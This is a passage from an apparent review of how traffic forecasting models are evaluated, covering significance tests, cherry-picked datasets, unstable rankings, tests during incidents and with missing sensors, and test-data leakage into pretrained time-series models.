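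They applied this to a penalty that discourages the network from using neighbours' readings. The penalty lowered the error for flow by 5.96 vehicles per hour (interval 5.15 to 6.89) but raised the error for speed by 0.013 mph (interval 0.008 to 0.018). A weaker penalty lowered the error for flow by 2.23 vehicles per hour (interval 1.74 to 2.80).

None of these intervals includes zero, yet the gain of 2.23 is below the team's own threshold of 4 for a single run. The interval is good evidence that one trained network would also beat the other on similar days, but not that the penalty would help again if the team retrained both networks with new seeds. Even the gain of 5.96 might not recur after retraining. To account for chance in both the training and the choice of test days, researchers would need to train each version with several seeds and test it on many days.

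Day-level resampling works less well on the standard traffic datasets, whose test periods are much shorter. With 12 days, a resample omits any given day about 35% of the time, so a single unusual day can widen the interval a lot. A simpler check is to count the days on which each model has the lower error. If two models were equally good and the days independent, one of them would have the lower error on at least 10 of the 12 days only 4% of the time, so a model would need at least 10 such days for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

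### Choosing datasets that flatter a model

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a large collection of datasets, uses a deliberately bad method to show how misleading a selection of datasets can be. The task was to classify time series, not to forecast them. The method discarded the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. It beat the standard method on all 20 datasets chosen for reporting, but was clearly not an improvement on the whole archive.

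In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque and colleagues measured the same effect in forecasting by comparing 13 models. By choosing the right four datasets, a researcher could present any of six models (46%) as the best and any of ten (77%) as among the top three. The risk of naming the wrong model as best was about 40% lower with six datasets than with three. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for both accidental and deliberate selection, so the figures do not imply bad faith. Only one of their datasets concerns road traffic, and its 207 series are daily, so it does not test forecasts for the next hour.

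Traffic models show a similar pattern. In Ghaffari and colleagues' comparison, TESTAM, STAEformer, PDFormer and SAGT each had the lowest MAE, or tied for it, on at least one of the six datasets. Researchers who used only one dataset could therefore have declared any of these four the best of the nine models.

### Small changes that alter the ranking

In *Position: There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) trained more than 3,500 networks to compare five recent models on 14 datasets. They ran 40 trials per model to choose settings by validation error, then trained the final version with three seeds. None of the datasets contains road traffic. The closest is PedestrianCounts, which holds hourly counts of pedestrians, and the forecasts are for 4 to 30 days ahead.

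Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer's mean squared error was 20% lower than that of the next best model, TimeXer (0.570 against 0.712, in normalised units). Without MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings, the lead shrank to less than 1%.

Brigato and colleagues then took six of the datasets and left out one of the four usual horizons at a time. They got three different winners:

| Horizon left out | Lowest mean squared error | Second lowest |
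|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | TimeXer, 0.435 | iTransformer, 0.437 |
| 192 steps | TimeXer, 0.417 | iTransformer, 0.418 |
| 336 steps | DLinear, 0.335 | PatchTST, 0.357 |
| 720 steps | iTransformer, 0.318 | PatchTST, 0.322 |

The ranking also depended on whether the team averaged each model's three seeds or took its best one. On PedestrianCounts, PatchTST had the lowest error with averaged seeds, but TimeMixer had the lowest with best seeds. Over all datasets, TimeMixer's error averaged 2,408 because training failed on exchange rates, but only 0.76 with its best seeds.

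Counting the datasets on which a model wins is also unreliable if some of them are similar. The iTransformer paper originally reported results on nine datasets, four of which record the same kind of data from electricity transformers. Averaging the results on those four into one raised the model's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%. Similarly, the traffic datasets PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08 all record freeway flows in California and could reasonably be counted as four results or as one.

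The input window is another setting that can favour some models. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) criticises giving every model the same window, usually 96 steps, often without justification. When Brigato and colleagues tuned DLinear, including the length of its window, its error on one weather dataset fell by 15%. The 12-step window used in most traffic tests may similarly put models that could use a longer history at a disadvantage.

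*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato et al., 2026) extended the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 networks, and again found that slight changes could overturn claims of progress.

### Rank tests across datasets

An average over datasets can depend on one extreme result, as MotorImagery shows. Rank tests avoid this by using only the order of the models on each dataset. For the Friedman test, a researcher gives the best model on each dataset rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on, and averages each model's ranks. With k models, N datasets and average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the statistic is

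χ² = 12N ÷ [k(k + 1)] × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)² ÷ 4]

The Friedman statistic grows as the average ranks move apart. Brigato and colleagues used it to test a sixth model, iPatch, which they had built to imitate the usual style of new proposals. iPatch had the best average rank, 3.07, and the others ranged from 3.43 to 3.71. These differences were not significant, though a typical paper might have presented iPatch as the new best model. The squared average ranks add up to 73.79, so the statistic is 4 × (73.79 − 73.5), or about 1.14, well below the 11.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. If all six models were equally good, differences at least this large would occur 95% of the time.

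The sign test counts how often each of two models beats the other and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if both were equally likely to win. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, which Brigato and colleagues report as significant with a p-value of 0.05. This is weak evidence, because an exact two-sided calculation gives 0.057, and this was the only significant result among 15 pairs of models, where chance alone would produce about one. However, iPatch was a modification of iTransformer, so this was the most natural pair to compare.

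The sign test is hard to pass for traffic models because there are so few datasets. With six, a model has to win on all of them to reach significance, and a sweep like that would happen by chance 3% of the time. D²STGNN beat Graph WaveNet on five of the six Californian datasets in the BasicTS re-run, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. Both percentages are too low, because the test assumes independent datasets and PEMS-BAY and PEMS04 both come from the Bay Area. Rank tests also ignore the size of each win, so they can miss a real advantage that is large on some roads and absent on others.

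### Many models and the same test days

Suppose 100 teams each design an equally good model and train it once on PEMS04. In Ghaffari and colleagues' results for that dataset, the median standard deviation between seeds is 0.13 vehicles. With that spread, the lowest of the 100 errors would on average be about 0.33 vehicles below the mean, a lead of nearly 2% due entirely to seeds. The winning team's error would probably be higher in a second run, even if the team had done nothing wrong.

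The number of attempts is hard to know. Manibardo and colleagues covered about 150 works on deep learning for short-term traffic forecasting from 2015 to 2020. These works did not all use the same data, but there must also be many unpublished attempts, since a team whose model fails to beat its rivals has less reason to write a paper. The problem extends beyond traffic forecasting. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises research on long-term forecasting for ranking models by marginal reductions in error on a few standard datasets.

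Reusing the same test days also affects how researchers design models, because later teams copy components that happened to suit those days. This may partly explain why D²STGNN's lead over Graph WaveNet on METR-LA almost disappeared on two LargeST networks.

Stricter thresholds help when a single paper makes many comparisons. A new model tested against ten rivals on six datasets, with three measures and three horizons, produces 540 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about 27 would pass a 5% threshold, half of them in the new model's favour. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, but it is too strict when the results are closely related, as MAE and RMSE are. It also cannot account for attempts by other teams, because that requires new test data.

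### Whether 1% or 2% matters

Even a real improvement may be too small to notice. If a driver plans a ten-mile trip on a road where traffic will move at 50 mph, and the forecast is 3.50 mph too low, the predicted travel time is about 54 seconds too long. Reducing the speed error by 2%, to 3.43 mph, makes the prediction about one second more accurate. For flow on PEMS04, 2% of Graph WaveNet's error is less than 0.4 vehicles in five minutes, which is smaller than the sensors' own error.

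Training time may be a better reason to choose between models with similar errors. In the English study, removing the encoder's graph layer cut training time from 121 minutes to 55.5 without a clear loss of accuracy at the half-hour interval. An authority that retrains its model every month would benefit more from the faster training than from a 1% reduction in error.

Small improvements can still add up if they are real. The published one-hour error on METR-LA fell by half a mile per hour over nine years, which is less than 2% a year but 14% in total. These figures come from different papers, so the true progress may be smaller.

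A small reduction in average error can also come from a large reduction at the times that matter. If a tenth of a model's total error occurs while queues are forming, and an improvement affects only those periods, a 2% reduction in average error means a 20% reduction in those periods. Researchers can show this only by reporting the error for those periods separately.

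## Tests during incidents, over longer periods and on other roads

An average error over all hours mostly measures ordinary traffic, because most hours are ordinary. Suppose that traffic flows freely in 90% of a test's readings and is congested in the other 10%, and that two models have these errors:

| Traffic | Share of readings | MAE of model A | MAE of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing | 90% | 2.0 mph | **1.7 mph** |
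| Congested | 10% | **10.0 mph** | 12.0 mph |
| All | 100% | 2.80 mph | **2.73 mph** |

Model B has a lower overall MAE than model A, although its error in congestion is 20% higher. Almost two thirds of model A's MAE comes from free-flowing traffic, which is easy to forecast.

If researchers scored only the congested readings, a model that always forecast a jam would do well, because its false alarms would not count. They can avoid this by reporting errors for both congested and uncongested readings, or by selecting the hard cases using information other than traffic readings, such as accident reports.

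### Windows with a recorded incident

*TraffiDent* (Gou, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines traffic sensor data with incident reports. It contains flow, speed and occupancy at five-minute intervals from 16,972 Californian sensors between 2022 and 2024, and 1.44 million incident records of seven types. Each incident record gives the freeway and the position along it, so researchers can match an incident to the nearest sensor or to all sensors within a chosen distance.

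For their forecasting test, Gou and colleagues used three months of flow data from 561 sensors. They compared eight models' errors on the whole test set with their errors on windows just after an incident. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | MAE, 5 min: all | After incident | MAE, 30 min: all | After incident | MAPE, 30 min: all | After incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
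| DCRNN | **11.90** | **13.62** | 14.84 | **16.92** | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Graph WaveNet | 11.99 | 13.73 | 14.88 | 17.15 | **14.2%** | **11.5%** |
| D²STGNN | 12.18 | 13.73 | 14.90 | 17.03 | 14.3% | **11.5%** |
| AGCRN | 12.54 | 14.48 | **14.62** | 17.21 | **14.2%** | 11.8% |
| LSTM | 12.58 | 14.17 | 18.68 | 20.93 | 18.0% | 14.3% |

The MAE was 10% to 18% higher after an incident for all eight models at all three horizons. The ranking changed much less. DCRNN had the lowest MAE at 5 and 15 minutes on both sets of windows. At 30 minutes, AGCRN fell from first to fourth, but the MAEs of the top four models were within 0.3 vehicles of each other, and the team reported no error bars.

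Gou and colleagues attribute the higher errors to the irregular traffic that incidents cause. Part of the increase is probably due to the time of day, because they also found that incidents cluster in the morning and evening peaks, when there are more vehicles and errors in vehicles are larger anyway. Every model's MAPE at 5 and 30 minutes was lower after incidents than on the whole test set, which supports this explanation. At 15 minutes, however, it was higher for seven of the eight models, which is hard to explain. A comparison with incident-free windows from the same sensors at the same times of day would isolate the effect of the incidents.

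Many incidents also barely disturb traffic. In another experiment, Gou and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish between accidents, other hazards and normal traffic using two hours of readings from the nearest sensor. The best classifiers were right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An average over all incident windows therefore probably understates how much a serious crash increases forecasting error.

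### Scoring sudden slowdowns and recoveries

Another way to find the hard cases is to look for abrupt changes in the recorded speeds. Kralj, Giaretta and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction*, propose a measure called Sudden Event Prediction Accuracy (SEPA). It works as follows:

1. Compare each speed reading with the same sensor's readings over the previous hour. If the speed is at least 20 mph lower or higher than any one of them, count a sudden event.
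2. Count the forecast for that moment as correct if it is within 10 mph of the true speed.
3. Ignore further events at that sensor for the next six steps, or 30 minutes, so that one queue does not count several times.
4. Divide the number of correct forecasts by the number of events.

For example, if the speed falls from 62 mph at 7:30 to 38 mph at 7:40, the reading at 7:40 is a sudden event. A forecast of 47 mph for that time is correct, and a forecast of 50 mph is not.

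Kralj and colleagues constructed two artificial forecasters for PEMS-BAY to show how little such events affect the usual measures. The first was perfect except at sudden events, where it was always wrong by more than 10 mph. It had an MAE of 0.09 mph and a SEPA of zero. The second made random errors throughout, all within 10 mph. Its SEPA was 100%, but its MAE was 1.53 mph, 17 times as high as the first forecaster's. RMSE was also lower for the forecaster that missed every event (0.99 against 1.77).

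The team then tested a real model, STGCN, in a system that divides the sensors among several local computers. Each computer trains a model for its own area, either with or without readings from sensors in neighbouring areas. In one version of the experiment, the results on PEMS-BAY were:

| Horizon | MAE with neighbours | MAE without | SEPA with neighbours | SEPA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 1.51 | 1.51 | 56.8% | 56.2% |
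| 30 min | 2.04 | 2.05 | 46.8% | 45.1% |
| 60 min | 2.75 | 2.75 | 34.1% | 29.9% |

Readings from neighbouring areas seem useless when the model is judged by MAE, but SEPA shows that they help it catch more sudden changes, especially an hour ahead. Which version is better can even depend on the measure used. With another training method, the version without neighbours had the better MAE at 30 minutes (2.09 against 2.12) but the worse SEPA (42.9% against 44.1%).

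Sudden events made up only about 0.3% of the readings in the team's hour-ahead test. Their rarity may help explain why graph networks often show little advantage over models that ignore neighbouring roads. Rodrigues expected data from neighbouring roads to matter most at short horizons, but here it mattered most at the longest. Even with that data, the model missed about two thirds of the sudden changes when forecasting an hour ahead.

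SEPA ignores false alarms, so a model that forecasts too many queues is not penalized on days when no queue forms. The 10 mph tolerance also favors mid-range speed forecasts, since a forecast of 45 mph counts as correct for any true speed from 35 to 55 mph. SEPA is therefore best reported alongside the MAE. Kralj and colleagues compared versions of a single model, so their results do not show how rival models would rank.

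### When a lower percentage does not mean a better forecast

Relative errors can make forecasts look more accurate during incidents than they are. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (Saroj, Myers and Niu, 2026) describes a network trained to forecast travel times on twelve routes in a simulation of Nashville. Its inputs are vehicle counts at 129 intersections with traffic lights and an indicator that an incident is under way. The simulated incidents block a lane for 30 to 50 minutes in the morning.

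The study divides the sum of the twelve routes' MAEs by the sum of their average travel times. This relative error was 9.67% on the full test set and 6.45% while a lane was blocked. Saroj and colleagues explain that the percentage was lower because trips took longer during blockages, while the error in seconds was no smaller. For example, an error of 120 seconds is 12% of a 1,000-second trip but 8% of a 1,500-second trip.

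WAPE has the same problem, because it also divides by the true values. The mix of routes can change the percentage too, because a two-minute error is 6% of a trip on the longest Nashville route and 33% on the shortest. Reporting the error in minutes avoids both problems. On the routes that the blockages affected, the error averaged 2.0 minutes and ranged from 0.7 to 3.7 minutes by location. Researchers who want a percentage could divide the errors in both conditions by the same number, such as the route's usual travel time.

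For speeds, the distortion is in the opposite direction. A queue makes trips take longer but lowers speeds, so the same error in miles per hour becomes a larger percentage. A model's percentage error during an incident could therefore fall if it forecasts travel times and rise if it forecasts speeds, even if its forecasts are equally useful.

### New incident sites and closed bridges

Saroj and colleagues also tested their model on lane blockages at thirty places where the training data contained none. The relative error rose to 13.62%. At most of these sites it was between 7% and 9%, but at one it was 63.94%. The model's input shows that there is an incident but not where it is, which may explain the large errors at some sites.

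Some of the increase from 6.45% to 13.62% may come from the design of the test. The team split their main data at random into windows that overlap by 14 of their 15 minutes, and they acknowledge that this makes the main results optimistic. The thirty new sites come from separate simulation runs but are on the same road network, so the result does not show whether the model would work in another city. It also does not show whether the ranking of models would change, because the team did not test rival models.

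*UniST-Pred* (Wang, Difallah and colleagues, 2026) tested larger disruptions using a simulation of traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers removed major bridges or stretches of freeway in six combinations. They compared their own model with STEP and with TSMixer, a network that does not use a road graph, on forecasts of flow one five-minute step ahead.

| Model | RMSE, all roads open | RMSE, six closure scenarios |
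|---|---|---|
| UniST-Pred | **3.62** | **3.58–3.61** |
| STEP | 3.89 | 3.90–3.95 |
| TSMixer | 3.90 | 3.87–3.89 |

The closures hardly changed the errors. STEP and TSMixer swapped second and third place, but their errors differ by at most 0.08. Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that UniST-Pred is robust, but the test may have been too easy. The average covers 7,709 road segments, most of them far from any closure. The simulator also repeats the day until travellers have settled on new plans, so the data resemble traffic after people have got used to a closed bridge. Such traffic is probably much easier to forecast than traffic on the first morning of the closure.

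### Gaps of a year or more

The standard test periods begin soon after the training data end, so they show little about whether forecasts stay accurate as a city changes. For *XXLTraffic*, Yin, Xue and colleagues (2024) collected up to 23 years of data from Californian freeways and about 11 years from major roads in New South Wales. In their hardest test, a model receives 96 time steps of data and must forecast up to 336 steps, starting one, one and a half or two years later. They used only sensors that had been recording since the early years, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

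Nearly all the results were poor. The errors appear to be in normalised units, so always forecasting the average would give a mean squared error of about 1 if traffic had not changed over the years. Most of the models scored above 1. The error did not rise steadily with the gap. In the Californian district that includes San Bernardino, the error of one model, MICN, at the shortest horizon fell from 1.56 with a one-year gap to 1.03 with a two-year gap. The years tested may matter as much as the length of the gap.

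The ranking changed as well. Yin and colleagues report that MICN, which does worst in conventional tests, did best in theirs. That was true of most of the Californian results, but in New South Wales PatchTST beat it at gaps of one and one and a half years. They also tested four of the models on hourly data without a gap, which allows a more direct comparison. DLinear is a simple linear model and Autoformer a more complex one that uses attention. These are their mean squared errors for 96 steps:

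| Californian district | DLinear, no gap | Autoformer, no gap | DLinear, one-year gap | Autoformer, one-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **0.159** | 0.241 | 1.500 | **1.301** |
| 4 | **0.161** | 0.178 | 1.396 | **0.819** |
| 8 | **0.253** | 0.305 | 1.771 | **1.153** |

In all three districts, DLinear outperformed Autoformer when there was no gap, but Autoformer did better when there was one. The gap may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the team prepared the data differently for the two tests.

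Forecasting next year's traffic is useful for planning a road, but it is a different task from forecasting the next hour. An hour-ahead model trained two years ago still receives today's readings, while the models in the gap tests were given no data more recent than a year before the forecast period. To measure how quickly an hour-ahead model goes out of date, researchers would have to train it on one year and test it on each later year with current readings as input. LargeST and XXLTraffic both cover enough years for such a test.

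### City streets and other kinds of traffic

Most sensors in the Californian datasets have only two direct neighbours, one before and one after them on the same freeway. City streets are far more interconnected. Velikonivtsev, Bazhenov and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Forecasting on Metropolis-Scale Road Networks*, compare models on the same two cities as the Yandex study of graph networks and linear models described earlier. The data run from July to the end of October 2024, and the last 18 days are the test set. Volume is the number of vehicles with GPS that use a street segment in five minutes, so it understates the true flow. These are the MAEs:

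| Method | Larger city: volume | Speed | Smaller city: volume | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value (persistence) | 2.64 | 4.58 | 0.96 | 4.24 |
| Value one week earlier | 2.54 | 5.70 | 0.93 | 5.48 |
| Linear model | 2.28 | 4.23 | 0.81 | 3.95 |
| Graph WaveNet | 2.37 | 4.52 | 0.79 | 4.20 |
| DCRNN | 2.21 | 3.99 | 0.77 | 3.70 |
| GNN-Mean | **2.04** | 3.75 | 0.74 | 3.40 |
| GNN-TrfAttn | 2.05 | **3.72** | **0.73** | **3.35** |

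Graph WaveNet did worse than the linear model in three of the four tests, and its speed forecasts were only slightly better than persistence. The team developed the two best models itself, using the same idea as in SVR-GNN, its model in the other study. These two models also trained faster than the older graph networks. In the larger city, training took 1.5 hours for GNN-Mean, 6.8 for Graph WaveNet and 7.5 for DCRNN.

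The ranking seems to differ from the one on freeways. In the BasicTS re-run, Graph WaveNet equalled or beat DCRNN on all six Californian datasets, while here DCRNN was better every time. These are different studies, so the cause could be the streets, the GPS data, the number of segments or how each team trained Graph WaveNet. Running the same code on a freeway dataset would help settle the question.

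In one study, Wang and colleagues tested models on several kinds of traffic, and the models' ranking changed a great deal from one kind to another. STEP had the lowest MAE on PEMS-BAY speeds, 1.79, compared with 2.69 for TSMixer. On taxi departures in New York, STEP's MAE was 10.41, twice TSMixer's 5.20. The team also grouped locations by traffic volume. On both datasets, STEP did better than UniST-Pred at the quieter locations, while UniST-Pred did at least as well as STEP at the busiest quarter of locations.

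In all these comparisons, researchers trained the models from scratch for each place. The results help an authority decide which design to train on its own data, but they do not show whether a model trained in one city would work in another. Researchers could not run that test on many models without changing them. AGCRN and STID, for example, have no learned numbers for sensors outside their training data.

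### Missing sensors

Models in published tests usually receive nearly complete input, but real sensors fail. Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, trained four models on complete data from PEMS04 and PEMS08. They then tested the models without retraining them, replacing all past readings from a random share of the sensors with zeros. They averaged the results over three random choices of sensors.

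The models forecast flow, speed and occupancy together. To combine the three errors, Hamad and colleagues divided each one by the standard deviation of that quantity and averaged the results. Mamba4Traffic is a state-space model, a newer type of network, and Trafformer uses attention.

| Model | PEMS04: all sensors | 10% missing | 20% missing | PEMS08: all sensors | 10% missing | 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
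| D²STGNN | **0.159** | 0.666 | 1.347 | **0.158** | 0.391 | 0.572 |
| Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | **0.320** | **0.466** | 0.164 | **0.316** | 0.487 |
| DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.589 | 0.229 | 0.433 | 0.644 |
| Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.259 | 0.394 | **0.485** |

Missing sensors changed both the models' errors and their ranking. D²STGNN was the most accurate model with complete data, but when 10% of the sensors were missing, its error on PEMS04 quadrupled and it came last. On PEMS08 it dropped to second place with 10% missing and third with 20%. Losses of this size are realistic. Hamad and colleagues cite a requirement that real-time systems have at least 90% of their information available, which allows 10% to be missing.

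The team also estimated when forecasts become unusable. They took a limit of 10% error from a guide for transport agencies and converted it into their own units by dividing 10% of each quantity's mean by its standard deviation. On PEMS04, the average error of D²STGNN and Trafformer exceeded the limit when 4% of sensors were missing, compared with 6% for DCRNN and 11% for Mamba4Traffic. On PEMS08, the share of missing sensors at which this happened ranged from 9% for DCRNN to 16% for Mamba4Traffic.

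These breakdown points probably overstate the models' robustness, because the limit is an average over speed, flow and occupancy. On PEMS04, a 10% error equals 0.77 standard deviations for speed, but only 0.13 for flow and 0.11 for occupancy. A model can therefore stay within the average limit while exceeding 10% error for flow or occupancy. The published figures imply occupancy errors between 0.17 and 0.33 standard deviations with every sensor working, so all four models exceeded the 10% limit for occupancy before any sensor failed.

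Replacing missing readings with zeros may have made the models look more fragile than they need to be. A speed of zero on PEMS04 is almost eight standard deviations below the mean, so a model trained on complete data receives values unlike almost anything in its training set. Repeating the last valid reading or filling in an average would give the model more typical values, and Hamad and colleagues suggest testing both. Either method could change the ranking again, as could training the models with some sensors switched off. Real failures also differ from random ones. If a communications fault cuts off a whole stretch of freeway, a graph network loses the neighbouring readings that could have made up for a single broken sensor.

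## Testing pretrained forecasters that may have seen the test data

Nearly all the models in the comparisons so far were trained on past readings from the roads they forecast. A pretrained forecaster is instead trained once on many time series, such as electricity demand, web traffic and rainfall. It can then forecast traffic on a road that was not in its training data, without any change to its parameters. That would save a road authority the cost of training its own model. But the training data may include the test data, which makes a good score harder to trust.

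### Forecasting without local training

An engineer gives the model a sensor's recent readings, from a few dozen to several thousand, and the model predicts the next 12. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) explains that Amazon's Chronos converts readings into a fixed vocabulary of tokens so that it can use a language model's architecture. Google's TimesFM instead processes readings in patches, or short runs of successive values. Some newer models also take examples from the target roads, each pairing a past window of readings with the traffic that followed. Developers still call these forecasts zero-shot because the model's parameters stay fixed.

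Suppose that a network trained on the first 60% of PEMS04 has an MAE of 19 on the last 12 days, and a pretrained model has an MAE of 18. The pretrained model is the better forecaster on this test if its training data excluded those days. If its training data included the whole file, its lower error may be partly because it memorized those days, while the other network was trained only on earlier weeks.

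### Direct and indirect leakage

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways test data can leak into a pretrained model. Leakage is direct if the training collection contained the test series itself, and indirect if it contained a related series from the same dates.

For example, a crash at 8:10 one morning might slow traffic at two freeway sensors, A and B, half a mile apart. Researchers later give a pretrained model A's readings up to 8:00 that morning and test its forecast of the readings that follow. If the model's training set included A's record of that morning, the leakage is direct. If it included only B's, the leakage is indirect, but the training set still contained the slowdown. A's readings up to 8:00 look much like B's, so the model may continue them as B's continued and predict a sudden slowdown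 that nobody could have foreseen. A graph neural network trained locally on earlier weeks also receives B's readings, but only those up to 8:00, before the crash.

### Traffic data in the public collections

The standard traffic datasets are in at least two large training collections. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024) documents LOTSA, the collection used to train Salesforce's Moirai model. LOTSA includes all six older Californian datasets, although METR-LA appears as Los-Loop. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes Los-Loop as speeds from 207 detectors on Los Angeles County highways, and the dataset's size in LOTSA exactly matches that of METR-LA.

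| Dataset | Readings per quantity in LOTSA | Sensors × time steps in the full file | Dates also covered by LargeST |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA ("Los-Loop") | 7,094,304 | 207 × 34,272 | No |
| PEMS-BAY | 16,937,700 | 325 × 52,116 | Yes |
| PEMS03 | 9,382,464 | 358 × 26,208 | Yes |
| PEMS04 | 5,216,544 | 307 × 16,992 | Yes |
| PEMS07 | 24,921,792 | 883 × 28,224 | Yes |
| PEMS08 | 3,035,520 | 170 × 17,856 | No |

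In every row, the number of readings equals the size of the full file, so LOTSA includes the test periods. It also contains about 4.5 billion readings from LargeST, enough for nearly all of that dataset's sensors over all five years. Removing the six smaller files would not remove all the overlap, because LargeST has readings from the same regions and dates as four of them, possibly from the same sensors.

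Moirai's developers acknowledge this and no longer count forecasts on any dataset from the Californian archive as zero-shot. They tested Moirai on hourly traffic in Istanbul instead. *Time-MoE* (2024) also lists LargeST, PEMS-BAY and the four flow datasets in its collection. The counts it gives for the five smaller datasets are 94% to 98% of those for the full files, so the collection must include most of the usual test periods.

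Other developers describe their training data only in summary. According to *fev-bench* (2025), benchmarks with fixed datasets normally rely on developers to report any overlap between training and test data, and detecting it automatically remains an open problem. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose checking for overlap by briefly training a model further on a dataset. Unusually fast improvement with little change to the parameters suggests that the model has seen the data before.

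### The 2025 paper and its two requirements

Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets used by 22 pretrained forecasters. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. They also found that an hourly traffic dataset seems to have been in both TimesFM's training data and its published evaluation.

They cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid as evidence that indirect leakage matters. Two models forecast metro ridership, and neither was trained on metro data. The one trained on bus, train and road data that ended before the test period had an MAE of 439. The other was trained on the same series up to the end of the test period and had an MAE of 248, which is 43% lower.

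Almost all the training series in the Madrid experiment were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case where a smaller share of the training series was related to the test data. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500 during the crash of early 2020. Extending the training data for the seven indices through 2020 lowered the MAE up to 1 May from 217 to 190, or 12%, averaged over ten seeds. After that date, the two versions did equally well. The paper gives no confidence interval for the reduction, but the ten pairs of results imply one of roughly 2% to 23%. That interval reflects only the variation between training runs for a single crash.

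The paper also reprints results on direct leakage from Aksu and others, who compared the original Moirai with a version retrained without the overlapping data. These are the scores for five-minute freeway speeds in Seattle, where lower is better:

| Moirai size | Short horizon: original | Retrained | Medium: original | Retrained | Long: original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
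| Base | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Large | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The paper labels these scores MAPE, but a MAPE of 83% is implausible for freeway speeds, so the scores are probably ratios to a baseline's error. The large model's score was 20% to 61% lower with the overlapping data, and the small model's was only 3% to 7% lower. On taxi speeds in Shenzhen, however, the original did worse than the retrained version at the medium horizon at all three model sizes.

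Meyer and colleagues conclude that a sound test has to meet two requirements:

1. Developers may train on any data they like, so the designers of the test must supply data that no model could have seen.
2. The test period must begin after the latest reading in the training data of any model in the comparison.

Under these rules, even a newly published sensor record cannot be used to test a traffic model that may have trained on data from neighbouring sensors for the same dates.

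### The 2026 rain-gauge study

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect of direct leakage on a released model. They used daily rainfall because Chronos had trained on some American rain gauges but not on others in the same network, as far as its published data show. They matched 299 records, value by value, to the Chronos training files and compared them with 300 records from the other gauges, all from 2010 to 2014. Each model received 512 days of rainfall and forecast the next 64.

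The main measure was cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what happened. MASE was useless here because most days are dry, so the models' median forecast was usually zero and models of very different sizes got almost identical scores.

All four sizes of Chronos forecast the records they had seen slightly worse than those they had not, partly because the rainfall in the seen records was harder to forecast. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for this difficulty, the 46-million-parameter version's cross-entropy was 2.3% higher, and so worse, on the records it had seen, with a 95% interval from 4.8% lower to 9.6% higher. Across the four sizes, the largest advantage from having seen a record that was compatible with the data was 4.8% to 5.2%, or 5.2% to 5.7% when the calculation allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

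Five models whose published training data did not list any of these gauges served as a check. They also did worse on the first group. Comparing Chronos with them gave an estimated advantage of 1.2% from having seen the records, with an interval from a 5.8% advantage to a 3.3% disadvantage.

The study could have missed a moderate effect. Its design had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11.5%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The upper limits are below 11.5% only because the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

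Yang and colleagues then planted rainfall records in a small training set to find how many times a model must see a record before it forecasts that record noticeably better. The threshold for exact copies was between 8 and 80 exposures for Chronos, TimesFM and Lag-Llama, while the small version of Moirai showed no effect even after 320. They estimate that Chronos saw each day of the rain records only about once in its original training. TimesFM was the only family whose forecasts clearly improved both after training on near-copies and after training on blends of a record with another series, so indirect leakage may be a greater concern for it.

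These thresholds come from further training on a set in which planted copies made up 19% of the records, so memorising was probably easier than in normal pretraining.

### Why the estimates differ

In the Madrid and stock-market experiments, the control model had seen no related series from the test period. In the rain study, however, the control gauges had neighbours in the Chronos collection, typically 39 kilometres away, and the control gauges' rainfall had a median correlation of 0.63 with the most similar nearby record. The limit of about 5% therefore applies only to the extra benefit of having seen a gauge's own record, and the total benefit, including any from its neighbours' records, could be larger.

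The models also differed in exposure, since the stock-market network could train on its small training set up to 20 times, while Chronos trained on each rainy day about once. Stock indices also fell together in early 2020, so knowing several of them made it much easier to estimate another.

The Moirai results are harder to reconcile with those from the planted records, but do not contradict them. Retraining changed the whole training collection, so the original model may have gained from learning general patterns on the same roads as well as from memorizing particular days. The largest gains came from the large model, which Yang and colleagues could not train stably in their planting experiment. Percentage differences in forecast error also cannot be compared directly with percentage differences in cross-entropy.

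Neither paper isolates the effect of neighbouring road sensors. Readings from sensors half a mile apart are probably much more similar than readings from rain gauges 39 kilometres apart, so the rain study's limit should not be applied to traffic.

### UNICON

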